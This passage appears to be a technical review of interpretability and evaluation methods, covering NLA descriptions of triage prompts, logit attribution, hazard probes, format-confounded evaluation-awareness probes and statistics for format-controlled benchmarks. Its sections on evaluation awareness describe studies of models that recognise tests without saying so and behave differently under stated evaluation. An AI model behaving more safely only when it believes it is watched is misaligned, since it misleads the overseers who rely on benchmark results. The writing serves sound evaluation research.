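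$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means that the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect recovery. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied a released NLA to layer 32 of the larger Gemma. Two judge models rated medical content and the answer scaffold as the main subject, a secondary subject or absent in each resulting description. At the last token of the patient's question, medical content was the main subject for all 60 vignettes. At the decision token in the letter format, the scaffold was the main subject and medical content was secondary for all 60. One description began "Structured quiz format with answer choices" and mentioned a medical or educational passage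 only at the end.

The descriptions suggest that information about the medical subject is still present at the decision token. They are weaker evidence that the scaffold displaces it. The researchers did not describe the decision token in the free-text format, so they cannot show that the letter format causes the change. The descriptions also seem to follow the nearest text. Medical content was secondary for all 60 vignettes at the letter D in the option list, next to "Go to the ER now", but absent for 52 of them at the letter B, next to advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks.

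The NLA's training makes this focus on nearby text likely. Before the reconstruction training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by Claude. They had asked Claude to list the features most useful for predicting the next tokens, in order of importance, and to finish with an item about the very end of the text. After an instruction to reply with one letter, the most useful feature for predicting the next token is that it should be a letter. The verbalizer would therefore probably put the scaffold first even if the state contained a detailed assessment of the patient.

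### How far to trust the descriptions

Asking the judges about the main subject at least suits the method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about general themes are right more often than its claims about details, which are sometimes made up. Dingeto (2026) found a similar pattern in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an audit of a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in the descriptions and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the test could detect an effect for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so most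 of the score came from the general topic.

A description can get the theme of a state right without explaining what the state does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation. For example, "quiz format with lettered answers" could identify the state before a triage answer without explaining why the model then writes B instead of C.

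A stronger test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The edit worked about half the time. Nobody has reported a similar experiment with the triage descriptions, such as changing "medical passage" to "medical emergency" and checking whether the letter moves towards D.

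In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a question closer to the format effect. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt with 30 multiple-choice questions that had a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used an NLA description to decide whether the square had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. One explanation they offer is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even an accurate description of the activation at the decision token might not show what answer a patient would have received without the scaffold.

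NLAs can still reveal information that is hard to get in other ways. In the same study, Qwen3-8B judged a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. Some information was also easier to recover from other layers. The triage study used only one layer, so its descriptions may have missed medical information elsewhere in the network.

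### Which features push towards a letter

The study's headline figures on the scaffold come from *direct logit attribution*, which estimates how much each SAE feature raises or lowers the logit of each answer letter. For feature $f$ and letter $\ell$,

$$\text{contrib}(f, \ell) = a_f\, W_{\text{dec}}[:,f]^{\top}\, W_U[:,t_\ell]$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's strength at the decision token, $W_{\text{dec}}[:,f]$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and $W_U[:,t_\ell]$ is the direction for the letter's token in the network's output step. The contribution is large when the feature is strong and the two directions are similar.

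Suppose each vector had only two numbers. A feature has strength 4 and direction (0.5, 0.1), and the direction for D is (0.2, 1.0). The dot product is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.2, so the feature adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to D's logit.

The researchers sorted the features by where in the prompt they were strongest. Features that peaked after the vignette, called scaffold-peaking features, supplied 93.2% of all contributions to the four letters in the small Gemma and 91.9% in the larger one. The three medical features contributed nothing because their strength at the decision token was zero.

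These percentages can mislead because they ignore the sign of each contribution, so features that cancel each other out or raise every letter equally still count in full.

| Feature | Contribution to C | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold feature 1 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Scaffold feature 2 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Vignette feature | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The absolute values of the contributions add up to 20, and the scaffold features supply 18 of that, or 90%. But D's entire 2.0 lead over C comes from the vignette feature.

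The real data are less extreme. The study also reports each group's contribution to the chosen letter's lead over the runner-up. In the larger Gemma, scaffold-peaking features supplied 77.4% of the lead and vignette-peaking features 22.6%, nearly three times their unsigned share of 8.1%. In the small Gemma, scaffold-peaking features supplied 115% of the lead, because the net contribution of the vignette-peaking features went to the runner-up. Ignoring cancellation therefore exaggerates the scaffold's dominance in the larger model, but scaffold-peaking features still supply most of the lead.

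A more serious problem is that the label "scaffold-peaking" covers any feature that is clearly stronger somewhere after the vignette than within it, whatever the feature represents. A feature that meant "the fourth recommendation fits this patient" could not become active until the model had read the fourth recommendation, so it would count as scaffold-peaking even though it depended on the patient's symptoms. On the choose-then-bind account, a model needs features of this kind to choose a letter. A model with perfect clinical judgement could therefore produce the same 92% or 93%.

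The formula also leaves out later layers. In the larger Gemma, the researchers measured layer 31 of 48, so about a third of the network comes after the measurement. Those layers can add information about the patient or erase what earlier layers wrote, and *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) showed that such erasure can make this kind of attribution misleading. The researchers describe the shares they report as linear projections rather than causal effects.

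The 20 strongest features at the decision token in the letter format had almost nothing in common with those in free text in the Gemma models, and the two lists overlapped by about a third in Qwen. But of the features found only in the free-text list, just 28% peaked on the vignette in the small Gemma, 9% in the larger one and 10% in Qwen. Many were strongest at closing punctuation or question marks. In both formats, the state just before an answer seems to be mostly about producing the next token, so a state dominated by scaffold features does not by itself show that the letter format has displaced information about the case.

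### Predicting and changing the answers

The researchers also trained probes on the small Gemma's last-token state to predict which vignettes would switch between right and wrong when the format changed. For the switch from letters to free text, the AUC was 0.77–0.78 in the late layers. This is well above chance, but the probe may not have detected anything about the format. C is an acceptable answer for 13 of the 14 vignettes that were right only in free text, so a probe that detected only moderate urgency could do fairly well. Several of the 14 also come in pairs, as two versions of the same scenario.

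In one variation, the formatting instruction came before the vignette, so it could affect how the model represented the vignette. The researchers used this layout only to predict switches, and the probes' accuracy rose slightly for one change of format and fell for another. Repeating the urgency probes with the instruction first would have tested the representation-shift hypothesis much more directly.

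Two experiments edited the small Gemma's internal states to test whether its letter answers would change. One removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats. The other subtracted the average difference, at several strengths. At most two of the 60 answers changed, both from C to B on vignettes where either letter was acceptable.

These results do not rule out a causal role for the format, because both edits were small. Removing the features changed the state by about 0.4% of its length on average, and even the strongest version of the second edit changed it by less than 7%. The researchers plan to use activation patching between matched prompts instead. The small Gemma's reassigned letters would be a good place to start, because both prompts ask for a letter and the answers often differ.

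### Hazard signals that do not reach the answer

A probe can also do better than a model's own answer when the model replies in free text. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which contained a clinical hazard. A program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day" and found them for 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on the model's internal states separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUC of 98.2%. The researchers subtracted the 45% from the 98.2% and reported a 53-point "knowledge-action gap".

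An AUC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards detected at one threshold. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of messages correctly, and the model's replies were correct for 70%.

The output score also depends on the keyword program, which missed replies that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" instead of "your doctor". A refined version raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut the reported gap to 25 points. More than half of the original gap was therefore due to scoring error, a common problem in free-text evaluations.

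The probe's 98.2% may be inflated as well. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patient encounters. A classifier that only recognised who had written a message would reach an AUC of about 83%. The probe did better than that, so writing style cannot fully explain its score. But it already scored 96% at the first layer measured, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the wording of the messages. Testing the probe separately on the physician's messages and the real ones would help show how much it detects about the hazard itself.

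Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by editing internal states. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model with a layer of 33,732 medical concepts that users can adjust.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
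| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting randomly chosen concepts worked about as well as adjusting the relevant ones. The SAE edit changed no outcomes. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for it, but the edit may have been too weak, or the autoencoder may have been too poor because they trained it on only about 63,000 token states.

The last two methods are nearly the same edit at neighbouring layers. Each adds the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the model's state, and the table shows the strongest setting for each. The results may overstate how well both work, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. They also counted corrections and losses only among hazards, which leaves out false alarms on harmless messages. An edit that made every reply more urgent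 would cause such false alarms while also correcting some misses.

Even with these advantages, the best edit left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, so engineers may be able to read a signal without being able to use it to change the answer. For safety monitoring, the researchers suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, because this would not require the model to act on the signal.

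*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar separation in a different task. Its probes distinguished invented entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering the model along the probes' direction did little to stop it making up facts about the invented ones. A different direction did make the model refuse, but it detected invented entities only weakly. This gap between detection and control appeared in four models and was present before instruction tuning. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results cannot show whether tuning causes, strengthens or reduces the scaffold's influence on a triage answer.

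## Probes and interpretability measures that pick up format by mistake

Evaluators also use probes to measure safety properties that a model's answers may not reveal. One is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, safety benchmarks overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Developers usually look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. A probe might detect that unwritten recognition, or it might detect only the format of the prompt, much as a probe for clinical urgency might detect the scenario rather than the urgency.

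### Two differences in one contrast

To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers need prompts from both tests and ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations over each kind of prompt and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They compared their probes with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. But benchmark prompts also differ from chats in other ways, such as lettered options and fixed headings.

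A small model shows why this matters. Suppose that being a test adds a vector $c$ to the activations, and that benchmark format adds a vector $f$. If every test prompt in the training data has benchmark format and no chat does, the difference between the averages is

$$v = c + f$$

and the probe scores a new prompt by the dot product of its activations with $v$. Let $c$ have length 2 and $f$ length 10, at right angles to each other.

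| Prompt | Added to the activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | $c + f$ | 104 |
| Chat request in benchmark format | $f$ | 100 |
| Test question in conversational form | $c$ | 4 |
| Ordinary chat request | neither | 0 |

With a threshold at the midpoint of the scale, the probe classifies all its training data correctly, but it also flags the reformatted chat and fails to flag the conversational test.

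Other conclusions depend on probes of this kind. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used them to argue that evaluation awareness grows with model size, but larger models may just represent format more distinctly. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) reworded benchmark prompts and kept the version that Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored as most like ordinary use. If the probe detects format, that procedure mostly selects for plain formatting.

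### Chat requests in benchmark format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by building the two missing kinds of prompt. For chat requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite real user requests from the ShareGPT collection as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, skipping any that suited neither form. For tests in conversational form, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

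The first probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat requests. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chats, so Devbunova sampled chats to match the questions' lengths, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probe's input was the last token's state in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A second probe, described below, was trained on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

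| Prompts | Format | Label | Usual contrast | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Benchmark | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Free-form | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Free-form | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Benchmark | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's errors match the toy example and were almost the same at every layer tested. Further rewrites helped identify format as the cue. When DeepSeek gave the chat requests an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe flagged almost none of them. When the rewrites had both an academic tone and benchmark format, it flagged 88% to 91%. Some early rewrites had accidentally included an answer. Removing those answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites flagged from 55–70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had been hiding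 part of the format effect.

These results show that the probe responds to benchmark format, not to formal language. It is less clear whether this is an error, because a user's request rewritten as a four-option question looks like an exam question, and a model that recognises tests would have good reason to treat it as one. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains little to suggest a test. A model may well infer from format that it is being tested, but the probe gives the same reading whether the model has made that inference or has only registered a list of options.

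### Paired training

Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups, a design called paired training. Each label now covers both formats, so in the toy example $f$ contributes equally to both averages and cancels, leaving $c$. The error rate on rewritten chats fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and Devbunova concluded that the probe had learned the underlying concept.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Devbunova trained the probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%, which came from the same sources. Every free-form test prompt came from MuTual, and DeepSeek had written every chat request in benchmark format, so a probe could get nearly everything right by recognising the source. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the original two groups. Since those lines contain little indication of their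 purpose, the perfect score on MuTual looks more like recognition of a dataset than of a test. Testing the probe on conversational questions from a benchmark not used in its training would help settle this.

Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Devbunova notes that probes by Nguyen and colleagues had consistently flagged safety benchmarks. Two measures of "evaluation awareness" can therefore give opposite results on the same kind of prompt.

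In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that models have an internal signal that survives changes of format. They trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B Instruct to separate test from deployment prompts in a situational-awareness benchmark, then reworded the prompts. The model's own accuracy at telling the two types of prompt apart fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or above.

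The rewording was a weak test of format, however. In one version, the researchers put the same sentence before every prompt, stating that the assistant was "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". Any difference in format between the two kinds of prompt remained, so a probe that relied on format would also have kept working. The fall in the model's accuracy would be expected if the model treated the added sentence as true, since its accuracy rose by 27.5 points on test prompts and fell by 57 points on deployment prompts.

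Their results on Devbunova's dataset are more informative. Probes trained on other prompts reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.75 in ten Gemma models at each model's best layer, and 0.46 to 0.60 averaged over all layers. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the scores inflates the first range. The results may reflect a weak signal that does not depend on format, but the AUCs are far below 0.98.

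### Evidence that does not use probes

The case for evaluation awareness does not depend on probes. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. Devbunova reports that the best models reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. Nayan and colleagues repeated the test on the chat transcripts with 37 open models, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714.

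Format also affects how well models recognise benchmarks. On Devbunova's four groups, the best of 32 runs scored only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. Both classified more than 90% of the real benchmark questions correctly, but almost none of the chats in benchmark format. Some of those errors may be reasonable answers, since the prompts look like exams. Even if models recognise a benchmark only by its format, the benchmark can be compromised if their behaviour changes as a result.

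A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

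Nayan and colleagues also tested whether models act on such information by adding different statements to harmful requests and measuring how often 35 models complied. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Models that behaved well only for graders would not show the second drop. These results show that behaviour responds to the stated context, but not that models are generally safer under test.

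### A label for every prompt

Probes are hard to validate because nobody knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply that information by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that did this, then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning.

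The mark closely follows the context stated in the prompt. When the prompt described the interaction as not being an evaluation, the mark appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every dataset shown. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5.0% of replies by default and 94.3% when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. Without such a statement, its frequency depended heavily on the kind of question, from 99.7% of replies on MMLU to 2.8% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The second stage of training may have strengthened that link, because the researchers used benchmark replies with the mark and chat replies without it, which confounded format with context.

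They then tried to predict the mark from activations, using probes built on the original model. They trained one probe on prompts that stated the context outright, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", which avoids the format problem in training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, this probe had an AUC of 0.931, but all the prompts in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the mark with an AUC of 0.973. On the other three datasets, the probe's AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

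The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across the four datasets, and the best methods from two other families reached 0.717 and 0.632. Comparing a probe with the simplest surface cue in the same data, as this study did, takes little work and can show that a score is misleading.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe in the same way from 16 pairs of prompts and obtained AUCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six models. They tested it on ordinary chats and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so format and context again varied together. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with whether replies mentioned being tested, never above 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

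### Harmful requests and "reasoning" features

This problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. A measure chosen because it separates two sets of text may be responding to any difference between them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests had learned instruction patterns and trigger words, and that counting short word sequences worked about as well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports slightly better results. Its probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

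Researchers can make the same mistake with SAE features. Several studies have identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that are stronger in step-by-step solutions than in other text, but these solutions also contain many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break this down". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why an SAE might favour the phrases. Its sparsity penalty shrinks every feature by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose a stock phrase adds 1 unit along one direction, while the reasoning adds a vector of the same total length spread evenly over 100 directions, or 0.1 along each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2, it reduces the phrase to 0.8 and sets the reasoning to zero in every direction.

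One test of real features used the 100 that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of several models and layers. A few of the words most strongly associated with each feature were inserted into the web text, which still contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes weak effects, and each feature was classified using the most successful of several ways of inserting the words. Large effects appeared in 23% to 66% of features in the main experiments.

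Word insertion is a useful first check because it changes the suspected cue and leaves the rest of the text much the same. For features that did not respond to it, another language model wrote counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that should activate the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 features tested met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, since the other model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples for each feature. The result counts against labelling single features as "reasoning", but reasoning could still be spread over many features.

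### Where the answer sits in a chain of thought

Format can also mislead experiments that change a model's input. To find out which steps of a written solution a model relies on, researchers corrupt some of them and measure the loss of accuracy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5 3B school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it from 97% to 21%, so the final steps seem to matter most.

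Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 points, but each solution ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The original drop therefore came mainly from corrupting the stated answer. A second experiment varied the reasoning steps and the final line separately.

| Steps in the solution | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
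|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

Garcia's conclusion that the final line matters far more than the reasoning holds when that line is correct, because corrupting the reasoning steps then lowers accuracy by only 5 points. But the model does use the steps, since correct ones raise accuracy by 38 points when the final line is wrong.

The position of a stated answer matters as well as its content. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question. Larger models were misled less often. When the steps were correct but the final line was wrong, Qwen 2.5 32B still got 94% right, so the problem may not affect today's strongest models.

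These experiments test how a model reads a finished solution, not how it writes one. When Garcia stopped two Qwen models after the first step of their own solutions, they could give fewer than 5% of the answers they eventually got right, so the later steps evidently helped them reach the rest.

Garcia recommends checking that the model cannot solve the problem without the solution, recording where the answer appears, and corrupting every part of the solution in turn. Removing the answer line is the most direct check, but the replacement text can itself affect the model's answer. When Garcia replaced the line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5 7B reversed the sign of its answer in 94 of 100 cases.

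### Features that predict errors and features that change answers

In multiple-choice tests, a feature that responds to an answer letter or a difficult topic may predict errors without helping to cause them. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguished features that only predict errors from those that help cause them in Gemma 3 1B and 4B, using eight datasets, three prompt templates and several answer orders. Sparse autoencoder features at the decision token predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.715.

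The researchers then ranked features by how strongly they depended on the correct answer's letter, the template, the order of the options, and the topic or wording of the text. They rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on any of these four measures. Further consistency checks left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates, and the main causal tests used 55 of these.

Changing these features had little effect on the answers. In 41,280 interventions on the question or the options, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The selected features corrected 0.19% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features. The direction of their effects varied across templates and answer orders.

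The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method that uses SAE features to detect errors. It predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, but randomly chosen active features reached 0.761. Of the features it used, 95.5% failed the format and content screen in every setting where the method selected them. The screen uses percentiles, so many features must fail it. If the four rankings were unrelated, 59% of all features would exceed the limit on at least one, which is still well below 95.5%.

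Changing one of HalluSAE's features shifted the gap between the logits of the correct answer and its strongest alternative by 1.76 on average at the decision token, compared with 0.15 for the screened features. Yet 3,650 interventions on HalluSAE's features corrected five wrong answers and made nine right answers wrong. These features were also active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the screened ones, so the two sets differ in more than their dependence on format.

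## Designing an evaluation that reveals a format effect

Devbunova tested reformatted chats, and Garcia tested solutions without a final answer line. The usual design lacks these conditions, and each one exposed an error. Evaluators can plan such conditions from the start. Correcting for format afterwards is much harder, because evaluators can't tell from a score in one format how much the score in another would differ.

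### Deciding what to measure and how people will use the model

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the property they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and to make the prompt format and style of interaction resemble real use as far as is practical. If a bank's customers will type questions into a chat window, the bank needs free-text results. A multiple-choice test is a fair substitute only if the bank has shown that its results agree with the free-text results. An insurer that has a model sort claims into four categories needs multiple-choice results and has little reason to test free text.

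The guide recommends the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but it allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Such results support claims about what each model can do with a well-chosen prompt, but not about which model is better under the same conditions.

Searching for a good prompt also uses up items. The guide suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, too few to detect most format effects. It makes more sense to choose the prompts using a handful of items and keep the rest for comparing formats.

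Before collecting data, the evaluator should write down the formats, the scoring rules, the treatment of unreadable answers and the smallest gap that would change a decision, because all of these are easy to adjust, even in good faith, after seeing the scores.

### Matched pairs that differ in one respect

Gringras's matched pairs changed the prompt, the form of the reply and the scorer together. Adding an intermediate condition helps to separate them.

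| Condition | What the model sees | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Question and four options | One letter |
| Listed | Question and four options | Free text |
| Open | Question only | Free text |
| Options only | Four options, no question | One letter |

The gap between Letter and Listed comes from the form of the reply, if both go through the same scorer. The gap between Listed and Open comes from the option list. The Options only score shows how well a model can do using only clues in the options. Every item also has to make sense in the Open condition, and the easiest check is to ask someone who has not seen the options to answer it.

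LM Evaluation Harness can run one dataset in several formats if the user adds a suffix to the task's name, but its built-in formats differ in several ways at once. Switching from the lettered format to the chain-of-thought format adds reasoning, removes the option list and changes how the program gets the answer. Users can also change the instruction, the labels or the answer cue separately in the settings, which is better for finding the cause of a format effect.

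Changing one factor at a time takes fewer conditions than testing every combination (5 instead of 16 for four factors with two settings each), but it misses interactions. In the triage replication, free text lowered accuracy much more with the patient's wording than with the original, so a test of the original wording alone would have made the output format look harmless. A reasonable compromise is to cross the two or three factors most likely to interact, usually wording and output format, and hold the others fixed.

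### Repeats, option order and controls

A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, even at a temperature of zero, partly because providers process requests in batches. If a model gets an item right with probability $p$, two runs in the same format disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9. Some items will therefore change from right to wrong between formats by chance, and repeating each prompt within each format shows how many. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports running each task five times. It points out that developers can target a model's failures if it always fails the same tasks, but not if the failures vary between runs.

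The runs should alternate between formats and go through the same provider. In Gringras's main study, the scoring program could not read 3.0% of Gemini's lettered answers from a provider with a tight output limit, compared with 0.6% from each of two other providers. If each format had gone through a different provider, this difference could have looked like a format effect.

The evaluator can balance the letters by rotating the options so that the correct answer appears once under each letter. With four options, this takes four runs, while testing every order takes 24. Rotation averages out a preference for A, but distinguishing a letter preference from a position preference also requires shuffling the letters, as Zheng and colleagues did.

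A non-safety control puts ordinary factual questions through the same formats and grader. If the control score moves as much as the safety score, the cause is more likely a general effect of the format or grading than one specific to safety. The control needs enough questions to be informative, and the ten factual questions about AI in Gringras's matched-format experiment were too few.

When testing an agent scaffold, the evaluator should also save the prompt of every sub-call. Gringras logged 1,285 sub-calls from 450 runs and searched them for option markers and words from the system instructions. In map-reduce, the instruction words reached every worker, but the answer options reached very few. Such a search can show that the model received an instruction but can't show whether the model followed it.

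### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 items in two formats. It gets 160 right by letter and 144 right in free text.

| | Free text right | Free text wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter right | 132 | 28 | 160 |
| Letter wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

Let $b = 28$ be the number of items right only by letter, $c = 12$ the number right only in free text, and $n = 200$. The items with the same result in both formats cancel, so the gap is

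$$\hat{d} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{28 - 12}{200} = 0.08$$

or 8 points. For the uncertainty, score each item +1 if it is right only by letter, −1 if it is right only in free text, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \hat{d}^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.0064}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

The 95% interval is $0.08 \pm 1.96 \times 0.031$, or about 2 to 14 points. An evaluator who treated the paired scores as independent would get an interval of about −0.3 to 16.3 points. That interval includes zero, so the same data would look inconclusive.

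McNemar's test uses only the 40 items whose result changed. If format made no difference on average, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{16^2}{40} = 6.4$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.011. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.017. Either way, a split as uneven as 28 to 12 would be unusual by chance.

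The test shows that the two procedures give different scores, but each procedure includes a scorer, so scoring errors may account for part of the gap. If a careful regrading of all the free-text answers found ten more that were correct, the free-text total would rise to 154 and the gap would shrink to 3 points.

The new interval depends on which ten items changed. If all ten were previously marked right only in the letter format, $b$ falls to 18, the interval runs from about −2 to 8 points, and McNemar's p-value is 0.27. If all ten were previously marked wrong in both formats, $c$ rises to 22, the interval runs from about −4 to 10 points, and the p-value is 0.40. The format effect is no longer significant in either case, although the model's answers have not changed.

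A 3-point gap could still be real, but an evaluator would need about 1,300 items to have an 80% chance of detecting it when 15% of items change between formats. Comparing the format effects of two models requires even more items. If each model's gap has a standard error of 3.1 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 4.4 points.

### Grading every format by the same route

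Converting replies in both formats to the same form makes the scoring more comparable. A program can replace the letter C with the text of option C, "Paris", and send it to the judge that grades the free-text answers. The correct verdict on a letter answer is already known, so this also reveals some of the judge's errors with little extra work. The judge may still make more errors on long replies, so people need to grade a sample from each format without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include items where the formats agree, because reviewing only the 40 items whose scores changed would miss correct free-text answers among the 28 marked wrong in both formats.

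Gringras's study shows how much a scoring rule can matter. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword search to classify refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench, although the registered plan specified a judge model. The final version compares the two methods on five exploratory findings.

| Finding | Keyword search | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
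| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Sub-calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Where models refuse within a scaffold | Three distinct types of model | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

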